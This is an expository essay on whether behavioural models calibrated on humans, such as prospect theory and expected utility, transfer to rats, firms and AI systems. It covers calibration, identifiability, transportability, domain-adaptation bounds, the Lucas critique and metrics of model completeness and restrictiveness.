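# Applying models of human behaviour to agents unlike humans

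## Applying a model of human choice to a different kind of agent

A behavioural model is a rule with adjustable parameters that predicts what an agent will choose in a given situation. Most such models come from studying people. Economists and psychologists watch people buy insurance or choose between gambles, and express the regularities they find as formulas. Researchers then apply some of these formulas to laboratory animals, firms, artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and minds that so far exist only in thought experiments. Whether this is justified depends on what the formula is based on and how the new agent differs from the people studied.

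Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its predictions match observed choices. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes it as searching the limited family of prediction rules a model permits for the one that best fits the data. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, give a toy example. Someone values an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing the same as a sure 3 dollars. A model with one parameter for dislike of risk can match that answer exactly. With the parameter set this way, the model predicts that the person would value a new gamble, a one-in-ten chance of 20 dollars and otherwise 10 dollars, at a little under 11 dollars.

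A domain is the population and set of situations from which a body of data comes. Transfer means using a model calibrated in one domain to predict behaviour in another. The target agent is the agent to which the analyst applies the model, as opposed to the agents whose choices were used to calibrate it. Domains can differ in their situations (the same people, new gambles), which Andrews and colleagues call covariate shift. They can also differ in how agents respond to the same situation, which is model shift. Applying a model of people to rats or computer programs risks model shift, and often the situations change as well. Liang points out that a model that predicts imperfectly in many domains can be more valuable than one that predicts very well in a single domain, because it lets analysts use existing data to make predictions in new domains.

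### Expected utility and prospect theory

Two models of choice under risk will serve as examples. Expected utility theory gives each option a score: the utility of every possible outcome, weighted by its probability and added up,

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i),$$

where $u(x_i)$ measures how much the agent wants outcome $x_i$. The agent picks the option with the highest score. If utility is simply the amount of money, the result is an expected-payoff maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted payoff.

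For decades economists used expected utility both as a standard of rational choice and as a description of what people do. The description fared badly. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, reviewed the violations and proposed cumulative prospect theory, a revision of a model they had published in 1979. It changes the older theory in two places. People value gains and losses measured from a neutral outcome, the reference point, where expected utility theory had them value their total wealth. And they weight outcomes by a distorted version of the probabilities. The value function is

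$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

and the weighting functions for gains and losses are

$$w^{+}(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},\qquad w^{-}(p)=\frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta}+(1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}.$$

Exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ below 1 mean that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. The parameter $\lambda$ is loss aversion: above 1, it gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The weighting functions inflate small probabilities and shrink moderate and large ones. (The word "cumulative" matters for gambles with several gains or several losses, where the theory weights the chance of doing at least this well and derives each outcome's weight by subtraction. With one gain and one loss, the value is just $w^{+}(p)\,v(\text{gain}) + w^{-}(1-p)\,v(\text{loss})$.)

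To calibrate the model, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a gamble and a list of sure amounts, and the student marked which amounts they preferred to the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman then fitted the parameters separately for each student. The median values were 0.88 for both exponents, 2.25 for loss aversion, 0.61 for $\gamma$ and 0.69 for $\delta$. Economists still quote these numbers as if they described people in general.

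### One gamble, two predictions

An agent that maximises expected payoff would accept a bet with an even chance of winning 150 dollars or losing 100. The bet's expected payoff is half of 150 minus half of 100, or 25 dollars, while refusing pays nothing.

Under prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters, the gain of 150 has a value of $150^{0.88}\approx 82.2$. An even chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.42, so the weighted gain is 34.6. The loss of 100 has a value of $-2.25\times 100^{0.88}\approx -129.5$ and a weight of about 0.45, so the weighted loss is −58.8. The total is about −24 in units of value, so the model predicts refusal. By the same formula, a certain loss of about 15 dollars has the same value as the gamble.

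With the median parameters, the formula predicts that people would accept the gamble only if the prize were at least about 274 dollars. When Tversky and Kahneman asked their students directly, the median answer was 202. Both figures imply refusal at 150, so the prediction stands. But the formula overshoots by about a third for the people it was fitted to, so it has some error even before it is applied to a different kind of agent.

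Expected utility theory does not predict whether an agent will accept this gamble until someone specifies the utility function. If utility is the logarithm of total wealth, a common textbook choice, the agent accepts exactly when it owns more than 300 dollars. The prediction then depends on the agent's wealth, which the description of the gamble leaves out.

### Three ways for transfer to fail

An expected-payoff maximiser is a special case of prospect theory, in which all five parameters equal 1 and the formulas return +25. An analyst who applied the 1992 calibration to such an agent would be using the right formulas with the wrong parameter values, and would get −24. This is the mildest of the failures, because a modest amount of choice data from the target would correct those values.

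It is also common among humans. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of decision biases in language models (AI systems trained first to predict text), cites two lower figures. A meta-analysis of 17 studies found 1.31, and a reanalysis of the data of Brown and colleagues, limited to lotteries with gains and losses of equal size and no ordering, found 1.07. With the other parameters at their 1992 values, the gamble breaks even at a loss aversion of about 1.32. A value of 1.955 therefore predicts refusal (about −16), 1.31 predicts near indifference (+0.4) and 1.07 predicts acceptance (+7). Even for humans, the prediction for this gamble depends on which estimate the analyst uses. Estimates for language models in *The psychophysics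 of affect in large language models* (2026) run from 0.88 to 1.585, so they also fall on both sides of the break-even value.

The remaining parameters are hardly more settled. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) collected 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering 52,000 people in 69 countries. On average, the value function bends more than in the 1992 estimates, with an exponent of about 0.67 for gains, compared with 0.88. A long list of study features explained about half of the variation in curvature, but only about a fifth of the variation in how people respond to probabilities. The best predictor was the method the experimenters used to ask the question, which should not matter according to the theory.

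A worse failure occurs when the functional form is wrong, so that no setting of the parameters reproduces the target's choices. For example, a firm with no cash owes 140 dollars tonight and will close if it cannot pay. Offered the gamble or a sure 130, it takes the gamble, because 130 would not cover the debt. Offered a sure 145 or an even chance of 1,000 and nothing, it takes the 145. Under prospect theory the first choice requires $w^{+}(0.5) > (130/150)^{\alpha}$ and the second requires $w^{+}(0.5) < (145/1000)^{\alpha}$. No positive exponent satisfies both. The firm's choices are sensible, but fitting the model to even thousands of them would yield only the least inaccurate version of a model with the wrong form.

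*Sex Differences in Risk Preference and c-Fos Expression in Paraventricular Thalamic Nucleus*, a study of gambling rats, cites work on monkeys whose gambling fits an S-shaped utility curve. On such a curve, each extra unit of reward adds more utility than the last when rewards are small, and less when they are large. A power function such as $x^{\alpha}$ bends in only one direction over the whole range of gains, so it can match either half of that curve but not both.

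In other cases, a variable in the model has no counterpart in the target, so the analyst has to make something up even to state a prediction. The reference point is the most likely example, and the choice of reference point can change the prediction. If a person receives 300 dollars just before the gamble and does not yet count the money as their own, accepting means ending up with 450 or 200, refusing means keeping 300, and every outcome is a gain. With the 1992 parameters unchanged, accepting scores about 152 and refusing about 151, so the model predicts that the person will accept a gamble it had predicted they would refuse. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that there was no formal theory of the framing step, which sets the reference point. Experimenters who work with people use common sense about what feels like "no change".

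That common sense soon stops being enough. In the rat study, the animals chose the risky option more often than the human pattern would suggest, and one explanation given in the study is that a rat's reference point moves from trial to trial. It is hard to say what the neutral outcome would be for a program that owns nothing. Fatigue and lifespan raise the same difficulty. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, notes that the value of exploring, rather than sticking with what already works, grows with the number of future chances to use what one learns. A model of human exploration therefore includes the time an agent has left, and software that its owner can stop, restart and duplicate has no single value for that time.

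*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) states the requirement formally. A sample can be used to compare theories only if it records every variable that any of them uses, and a rule carries over "without translation" only if the same situations and recordable outcomes are available. Einsiedler calls this sharing a domain, and treats a change of population as a new "environment" within that domain. Otherwise, someone has to translate the rule. If the prediction is then wrong, the error may come from the model or from the translation, and we can't tell which from the wrong prediction alone.

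### Calibrated models and derived models

The −24 came from a calibrated model, a formula fitted to the choices of 25 students. The +25 came from a derived model, one whose predictions follow from assumptions about what a rational agent with given aims would do. Here the assumptions are that the agent wants money and always picks the option with the highest expected payoff, and no data was used.

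Trusting a calibrated model on a new agent requires either choice data from that agent or similar agents, or a reason to think that the cause of the pattern in people also operates in the new agent. Having such a reason depends on knowing the cause. Imai and colleagues discuss several accounts in which people distort probabilities because their mental representation of numbers is noisy. If those accounts are right, there is no reason to expect the same distortion in a program that multiplies exactly.

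Applying a derived model to an agent requires evidence that the agent meets the model's assumptions. Human data can refute those assumptions for humans without showing whether they hold for other agents. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two choices between bets on the next day's stock prices. The second pair of bets differed from the first only in a payment common to both options, which cannot change anyone's preference under expected utility theory. The most common pattern, shown by 53 percent of the managers, was to switch. This is good evidence against expected utility theory as an account of money managers, but it has no bearing on whether the theory describes a trading program.

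*The rat frontal orienting field dynamically encodes value for economic decisions* describes an experiment in which rats chose between a sure reward and a lottery, with a tone signalling the size of the lottery prize. The rats rarely took the lottery when its prize was smaller than the sure reward, and they took it more often as its expected value rose. Both findings fit an agent that maximises some utility. But 19 of the 22 rats were risk averse, so those rats were not maximising expected payoff.

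The assumptions behind a derived model need checking for each AI system. *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) describes the field as trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, but that aim is weak evidence that any particular system meets the assumptions. In practice, many models are hybrids. When Andrews and colleagues fit expected utility to data, they take the probability-weighted sum from theory and the curvature of the utility function from human choices, and the two parts need separate support.

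### How target agents differ from people

Neither kind of model can predict a choice until the analyst knows the agent's goals. Economists usually assume that a firm pursues profit for its owners, so the 150 and the −100 are easy to interpret. The goals of AI systems can be less straightforward. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its language model Claude should behave, directs Claude to help its "principals", the businesses and users it works for. If Claude weighs the gamble for a user, the user's money is at stake, and the user's attitude to loss should determine whether Claude accepts.

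Computing limits group the candidates differently. Griffiths argues that human minds are shaped by limits on time, computation and communication between brains, and that the same limits apply to every animal, so in this respect a rat is closer to a person than a program is. AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, trained on more games than a person could play in many lifetimes. Firms fall somewhere between people and programs, because dividing labour and keeping written records let them exceed the limits of one brain and one life.

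Memory matters to any model in which past wins and losses affect the next choice. A firm's files can outlast everyone who wrote them, but Claude's constitution raises the question of how Claude should feel about "losing memory at the end of a conversation". It also says that some human concepts may apply to Claude only in modified form or not at all.

Copying causes the most trouble for applying prospect theory to the gamble. Operators can copy what one AI system learns into another, and Griffiths observes that being eaten by a tiger need not be a bad outcome for a system that has already passed on its data. Suppose a hundred copies of one program each face the gamble independently and pool the results. The expected total is +2,500, and the chance that the pool loses money is just under 2 percent. With the 1992 parameters, prospect theory predicts that every copy will refuse the gamble if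 each copy counts as an agent, but that the pool will accept all hundred gambles together if the pool counts as the agent. The theory doesn't specify which to count as the agent, because the question never came up with human subjects.

The last difference is the agent's origin, which can make transfer more likely to succeed. Rats share an evolutionary history with people, and firms consist of people. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may reproduce human patterns of choice without the fear of loss or the noisy perception behind those patterns in people. GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths equates to over 5,000 years of continuous speech. A pattern learned this way could match the human calibration on every gamble tried and still disappear after the next round of training.

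## What human data cannot show about other minds

Tversky and Kahneman fitted prospect theory to 25 people. With 25 million they would have measured the human parameters far more precisely, and they would still not have known which of those parameters a rat, a firm or a program shares. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Every choice in the calibration data came from a human.
2. Data cannot reveal the effect of a factor that has the same value in every observation.
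3. So human data alone cannot tell an analyst which parts of the model depend on the chooser being human.

A small regression with invented numbers shows why the second step holds. An experimenter offers people gambles with a positive expected payoff. They accept 60 percent of the gambles with low stakes and 20 percent of those with high stakes. Let $y$ be 1 if the chooser accepts, $s$ be 1 if the stakes are high, and $h$ be 1 if the chooser is human:

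$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 h + \beta_3 (s \times h) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta_2$ is the effect of being human on acceptance at low stakes, $\beta_3$ is its effect on how the chooser responds to stakes, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Because $h$ is 1 in every row of the data, the equation collapses to

$$y = (\beta_0 + \beta_2) + (\beta_1 + \beta_3)\, s + \varepsilon.$$

The "human" term has merged with the intercept, and its interaction with stakes with the slope. The data determines the two sums, 0.6 and −0.4, but not how either sum divides. If $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are both zero, being human makes no difference, and a program would accept gambles at the same rates as humans, 60 percent and 20 percent. If instead $\beta_0 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = \beta_3 = -0.4$, a program would accept every gamble, as an expected-payoff maximiser does, and all the caution would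 be specific to humans. Both versions fit the human choices equally well. In practice an analyst leaves $h$ out of the equation, and anyone who then applies the result to a program has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are zero.

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines a quantity as identifiable, under a set of assumptions, if any two complete models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same data also imply the same value for the quantity. The two versions above imply the same human data, but the program accepts 20 percent of high-stakes gambles in one and all of them in the other. Human data therefore does not identify the program's acceptance rate.

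Human models may still work on other agents, since $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ might be zero, but any reason to think so has to come from outside the human data. Adding data on rats would help with rats, but it would not settle the figure for programs, because non-human agents also differ from one another.

### How far human variation reaches

People differ in age, culture and ability, though, and an analyst can use those differences. Suppose being human affects choice only through things that vary among humans, such as how many years a chooser has left or how accurately it calculates. The analyst could then estimate the effect of each from human data and predict a program's choices from where the program falls on the same variables. This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how much of the human variation researchers have sampled and whether the program lies within the sampled range.

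Studies of human behaviour have sampled little of humanity. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, cite an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96 percent of subjects came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12 percent of the world's population. They coined the acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for such subjects, and it also describes the graduate students Tversky and Kahneman studied.

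Sampling in psychology has changed slowly. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, examined 1,293 samples in five British psychology journals from 2021 to 2023. About 68 percent were Western and 19 percent came from elsewhere, including 1.2 percent from Africa. The remaining 13 percent had no reported country, and if most of those were Western, the Western share could be as high as 80 percent. *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants* (2025) reports that 9 percent of samples in the American journal *Psychological Science* were non-Western in early 2023, compared with 10 percent in both 2014 and 2017.

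When researchers tested a wider range of people, some supposedly basic findings did not hold everywhere. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no detectable illusion. Henrich and colleagues mention a comparison of choices under risk in which both industrialised samples avoided risk when gambling for gains, while both small-scale societies sought it. They also mention Ugandan farmers who distorted probabilities along an S-shaped curve, whereas prospect theory predicts an inverse S. These comparisons involve few populations, so they can't show which group is unusual.

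In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, neither player gets anything. In industrialised countries, proposers typically offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders often reject offers below about 30 percent. Nowak, Page and Sigmund tried to explain this behaviour by evolution. Their model of the game as played in experiments did not produce it, but did once they added reputation. They concluded that the game reveals an evolved human capacity for fairness.

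Experiments in 23 small-scale societies later found some populations that made low offers and did not reject them, roughly as the model had predicted before reputation was added. Henrich and colleagues ask what would have happened if the theorists had been Tsimane, forager-farmers of the Bolivian Amazon, and had only Tsimane data. Those theorists would have seen no need to add reputation to the model. In either case, the theorists would have mistaken a trait shared by all their available subjects for a trait of the species. Theorists who have only human data can likewise mistake a trait shared by all humans for a trait of any agent that makes choices.

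Comparing societies can help identify what shapes behaviour only when the relevant factors vary between them. In ultimatum game experiments, for example, greater reliance on markets and adherence to a world religion each predicted higher offers, which researchers could discover because societies differed in both. But in every society studied, people come to understand that someone else can hold a false belief. Comparing societies therefore cannot show whether this ability requires a human brain, requires a childhood among other people, or would be acquired by any competent reasoner. Human data is least able to separate the causes of universal traits, even though these traits seem the safest to extend to other minds. Separating those causes requires comparisons with non-humans. Haun and colleagues, for example, found that great apes and young German children both prefer to remember where things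 are by their surroundings rather than by left and right.

Human data also cover a limited range. Griffiths ties the value of exploring to the time an agent has left. That time differs among people, but human ages cover only a few decades. A straight line and a curve that levels off could fit those decades equally well and give very different predictions for software that its owner runs for a thousand years. Evidence that models carry over between groups of people has the same limit. The forecasts that Andrews and colleagues derive from 44 human subject pools assume, in their basic form, that a new pool comes from the same distribution as the old ones.

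### Reweighting and its assumption

Researchers face a milder version of the problem whenever they apply a finding from one city to another. Pearl and Bareinboim worked out when this is valid, a question they call transportability. They complain that researchers prefer "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", so most writing on the subject lists what might go wrong and rarely states what would make the transfer valid.

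In their leading example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New York's population is older. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the effect in New York is the average of the age-specific effects, weighted by New York's ages:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

The asterisk marks the target population, $z$ is age, and $do(x)$ means that an experimenter sets the treatment rather than letting people choose it. The first factor in the sum comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from New York's records.

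The same arithmetic applies to the invented gambles. When half have low stakes and half have high stakes, people accept $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.40$ of them. If a program will face 10 percent low stakes and 90 percent high, reweighting gives a predicted acceptance rate of $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.24$. Without reweighting, the analyst would predict 0.40, which would be wrong even for people facing the new mix.

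The 0.24 is right only if the program responds to each level of stakes as people do. An expected-payoff maximiser accepts all of these gambles, so its rate is 1. A program with the human rates reversed, accepting 20 percent at low stakes and 60 percent at high, has a rate of $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.56$. The mix of stakes is the same in all three cases, and the analyst has observed nothing else about the program. Measuring the mix more carefully would refine the 0.24 but would not bring it closer to 0.56 or 1.

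Pearl and Bareinboim show the assumption in a selection diagram. The analyst draws arrows from causes to effects, then adds a marker pointing at every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. For the two cities, a marker points at age and none points at the outcome, which means the analyst assumes that people of the same age respond alike. If a marker points directly at the outcome, and nothing else influences both treatment and outcome, the analyst can still get the answer by observing the target population, but the original experiment contributes nothing to it. If every variable has a marker, the populations share no known mechanism and no finding transfers. Pearl and Bareinboim say the analyst must already know where to put the markers, and they concede that this knowledge is more demanding than the knowledge needed to draw the causes within one population.

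A correlation between ability and behaviour among people may not extend to other agents if the ability merely reflects another trait that affects the behaviour. In a variant of their example, researchers record language skill instead of age. Skill does not affect how people respond to the treatment but reflects their age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same score differ in age and respond differently. Similarly, suppose people who do well in arithmetic accept more gambles only because they tend to be richer and can afford to lose. A program with a perfect arithmetic score has no savings, so its willingness to gamble cannot be predicted from that score.

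Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sorts the possible differences between populations into three levels, which are how common a factor is, how strongly it acts, and whether it acts at all. Reweighting adjusts only for the first. In Khosrowi's example, supplementary teaching might raise the benefit of schooling in one place but lower it in another, where classmates stigmatise the children who receive it. Counting the children who receive it in the second place would not reveal that the effect is reversed there. In the gamble, the mix of stakes belongs to the first level, a different degree of loss aversion to the second, and the absence of any reference point to the third.

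### A bound with a term that only the target can supply

Machine-learning researchers have put the same dependence into a formula. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a rule $h$ that sorts cases into two classes, such as gambles an agent accepts and gambles it refuses. The analyst has chosen the rule using data from a source domain and wants to know how often it will err in a target domain. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, the bound is

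$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right].$$

The analyst estimates the source error, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, from human choices. The middle term measures how much the two sets of situations differ, relative to the family of rules $\mathcal{H}$ the analyst considers. It is large if some pair of rules in $\mathcal{H}$ disagrees much more often in one domain than in the other. Estimating it requires only a list of the gambles each kind of agent faces, not their choices.

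The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the single rule that does best on both domains together. It includes that rule's error on the target, which nobody can compute without knowing what the target chooses.

Suppose people and a program face the same gambles, so the bound's middle term is zero, and the model mispredicts people's choices 5 percent of the time, the lowest rate any rule in its family can achieve. If the program chooses as people do, $\lambda$ is 0.10 and the bound guarantees an error of at most 15 percent. If the program disagrees with people on 60 percent of the gambles, any prediction for those gambles is wrong about either people or the program, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.60. The bound rises to at least 65 percent, and the model's actual error on the program is at least 55 percent. Without observing the program's choices, the analyst would get the same measurements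 in both cases.

Ben-David and colleagues know this and mostly have in mind problems where $\lambda$ is small. One of their examples is adapting a spam filter trained on many people's email to a new user, and users broadly agree on what counts as spam. An earlier version of the bound directly includes the difference between the two domains' true answers, which they "expect to be small". That expectation is reasonable for email, but applying it to a new kind of mind assumes that the mind is similar to ours in the relevant way, which is the question being asked.

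They also show that if the analyst chooses the rule by its error on a mixture, with weight $\alpha$ on target choices and $1-\alpha$ on source choices, the gap between the mixed error and the target error is at most $(1-\alpha)$ times the sum of the middle term and $\lambda$. Putting more weight on target choices reduces the influence of the unknown term, but it also means relying more on what may be a small sample.

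### The Lucas critique

The best-known form of this worry in economics is Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that forecasters could not use relationships estimated under one government policy to predict the effects of another. People choose what is best for them given the policy they expect, so a new policy changes how they decide and therefore changes the estimated relationships. The standard example is the Phillips curve, a historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. If firms hired more because they mistook a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own goods, the pattern would last only as long as inflation surprised them. A government that tried to lower unemployment through permanently higher inflation would fail once firms came to expect that inflation.

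Incentives can shift as well as expectations. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, retells the case of an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. But growing two crops meant harvesting fast, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire labourers. Wages for the poor fell, and landowners had less reason to provide the feasts and bonuses that had secured them workers. A model of the village that was accurate when the irrigation began could have been wrong a few years later.

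Lucas's followers responded by building models from tastes and technology, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed, and deriving people's decisions from those. It's doubtful how well this worked. Uneasy Money's blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that these models had to be drastically simplified before they could produce any numbers, and that unstable parameters are a reason to distrust the predictions of every econometric model, including these.

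Even if the remedy had succeeded completely, it would not have been enough for agents unlike humans. It relies on finding the part of the model that stays the same when policy changes, and for most policies people's tastes are a reasonable candidate. But replacing people with programs changes the tastes too. A loss aversion coefficient of 2.25 might hold for people through many tax reforms and still not apply to the software that files their returns.

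### The extrapolator's circle

Reweighting, the bound and Lucas's remedy all require evidence that the target shares some mechanism with the people studied. This evidence is hard to get, because researchers extrapolate when studying the target directly is impossible, unethical or too expensive. To justify the extrapolation, they have to know that the target resembles the model in the relevant respects, but if they knew that much about the target, they would seem to no longer need the model. In the philosophy of biology, LaFollette and Shanks raised this problem in 1996 about animal experiments, and Steel named it the extrapolator's circle.

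Khosrowi considers a case where $X$ causes $Y$ through $Z$ in one population, and someone wants to know whether it does so in another. Showing that $X$ affects $Z$ and $Z$ affects $Y$ in the second population would justify the extrapolation, but it would also answer the question without evidence from the first.

One option is to assume that other minds resemble human ones unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Steel calls this simple induction. Trott points out that people who know less about a mind have fewer reasons to doubt the resemblance, so the assumption would, oddly, look best justified for the minds they know least about. These would include minds that nobody has yet built or studied.

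Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. The researcher first works out the chain of causes in the model, then compares it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. A late stage through which every influence must pass is especially informative. If the original cause's effect also appears at that stage in the target, earlier differences have not blocked it, so the researcher does not have to examine them one by one.

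Steel's main case is aflatoxin, a poison from mould on food. It caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also carried hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too, and an experiment to separate the two causes would have been unethical. Researchers instead compared how rats, mice and humans metabolise the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in a dish also developed the kind of mutation found in exposed rats. So rats were the better guide to humans, and researchers reached that conclusion without tracing the whole process in a living person.

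A similar test could be applied to the noisy-number account of how people distort probabilities. An analyst could check how precisely a program represents numbers without offering it any gambles. If the representation is noisy, that would support predicting the same distortion in the program. If it is precise, a language model might still show the distortion, because it could have learned it from human text. The method works only if nothing bypasses the stage the analyst checked, and learning from text would bypass it. The method also establishes only whether a cause operates in the target, not how large its effect is, which a prediction like 0.24 requires.

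Critics doubt that Steel has escaped the circle. Khosrowi reports that Julian Reiss questioned whether even the aflatoxin researchers did. Khosrowi's own objection is that the researchers had unusually favourable evidence, because people had already eaten the poison and developed the cancer. They had to attribute an observed effect to one of its possible causes. Policy-makers usually want to predict the effect of something that has not yet happened in the target, so they have no records of its effects there.

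Khosrowi's example is a plan to hand out free insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria. In one population, people hang the nets properly and infections fall. In another, people might use them for fishing. If nobody in the second population has ever received a net, the numbers of nets handed out and hung are both zero for everyone, so statistics on that population can't show how one would affect the other. The regression at the start of this section has the same problem. Handing out some nets there would show the effect, but extrapolation was supposed to replace such direct study of the target.

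Khosrowi recommends gathering other kinds of evidence. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask villagers, who may well be able to say that they would fish with the nets. People misjudge their own future behaviour and sometimes have reasons to misreport it, so their answers need checking against other sources, and they won't give a numerical estimate. But the answers can make it more or less reasonable to assume that the mechanism is shared, and reweighting can then supply the estimate. Some of this work is possible with existing AI systems, because an analyst can test their components one at a time. A mind that exists only in a thought experiment has no components to test, so the analyst has only its description.

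## Criteria for judging whether a model will transfer

An analyst who has no data on the target agent's choices can still measure three properties of a model proposed by Liang. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation in behaviour that the model captures. Restrictiveness is how much conceivable behaviour it rules out. Portability is how well its predictions hold up outside the domain where its parameters were estimated. High scores on human data cannot prove that a model will work on a rat or a program, but they help an analyst decide which models are worth trying and how informative a success would be.

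### Completeness

People who face the same gamble give different answers, so a formula that uses only the prizes and probabilities cannot predict every answer. Completeness allows for this by comparing a model's error with that of a naive baseline and with the lowest error achievable from the same inputs:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{Err}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{Err}_{\text{best}}}$$

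Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, calculated the completeness of a three-parameter version of prospect theory. Their data were 8,906 certainty equivalents for 25 gambles over gains. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a subject considered as good as the gamble. The baseline, which predicts that people value a gamble at its expected payoff, had an average squared error of 98.32. Prospect theory's was 63.75. The best achievable error, 61.87, came from a lookup table that predicts the average answer to each gamble. Completeness is therefore (98.32 − 63.75)/(98.32 − 61.87) = 34.57/36.45, or about 0.95.

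The remaining 61.87 is disagreement among people. No formula using the same inputs could reduce it, but a formula that also used the subject's age might.

Economic models do not always score this well. Liang lists several problems for which they are nearly complete, including predicting the average rate of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They do much worse at predicting first moves in unfamiliar games and the value people put on gambles with unknown probabilities. One well-known model of learning was only about 30 percent complete for a repeated game. Liang considers it an open question what distinguishes the problems on which the models do well.

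Completeness is also unreliable when the baseline's error on the target is close to zero. If an agent values every gamble at exactly its expected payoff, the baseline is already perfect, so the denominator is zero and completeness is undefined. Suppose a program comes close to that, so that the baseline's error is 0.1, the best achievable error is 0 and a human-calibrated model's error is 10. The model's completeness is (0.1 − 10)/0.1 = −99. The model is wrong about this program, but its score is so extreme mostly because the denominator is tiny, and the raw errors would be more informative.

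### Restrictiveness

A model can be nearly complete because it captures how people choose, or because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. To tell these apart, Fudenberg and colleagues fitted prospect theory to made-up data. They generated 100 sets of random answers to the same 25 gambles. The only rules were that each answer had to lie between the gamble's two prizes and that a plainly better gamble could not get a lower value. Restrictiveness is the model's error on such data relative to the baseline's, averaged over the random sets:

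$$r = \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mu}\left[\frac{d(\mathcal{F}_\Theta, f)}{d(f_{\text{naive}}, f)}\right]$$

Here $f$ is one set of made-up answers, $\mu$ is the distribution that generates them, $d(\mathcal{F}_\Theta, f)$ is the error of the model's best fit to $f$, and $d(f_{\text{naive}}, f)$ is the baseline's error. Suppose there are two random sets, on which the baseline's errors are 100 and 50 and the model's are 20 and 30. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.6, so restrictiveness is their average, 0.4. A score of 0 means the model can match any set of answers, and a score of 1 means it never improves on the baseline.

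Prospect theory scored 0.29, meaning that it was on average 71 percent complete on random answers, compared with 95 percent on real ones. It would have had most of its success with people whatever they had answered, as long as their answers followed those two rules.

Suppose a researcher fits prospect theory, a model of human choice, to a program's certainty equivalents and finds it 75 percent complete. This is weak evidence that the program chooses as people do, because random answers would have given about 71 percent. The same result would be much better evidence if it came from a model that usually fits random data poorly.

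Fudenberg and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the theory, which fix some parameters at neutral values:

| Parameters left free | Completeness on real answers | Average completeness on random answers | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value curvature and both weighting parameters | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Both weighting parameters | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Value curvature and one weighting parameter | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
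| Value curvature only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The version with only probability weighting is slightly less accurate but rules out much more. Expected utility is the most restrictive of the four, but it fits real people no better than it fits random answers, so restrictiveness alone does not make a model good. Counting parameters would not have revealed these differences, since the two middle versions have two parameters each but differ in both accuracy and restrictiveness.

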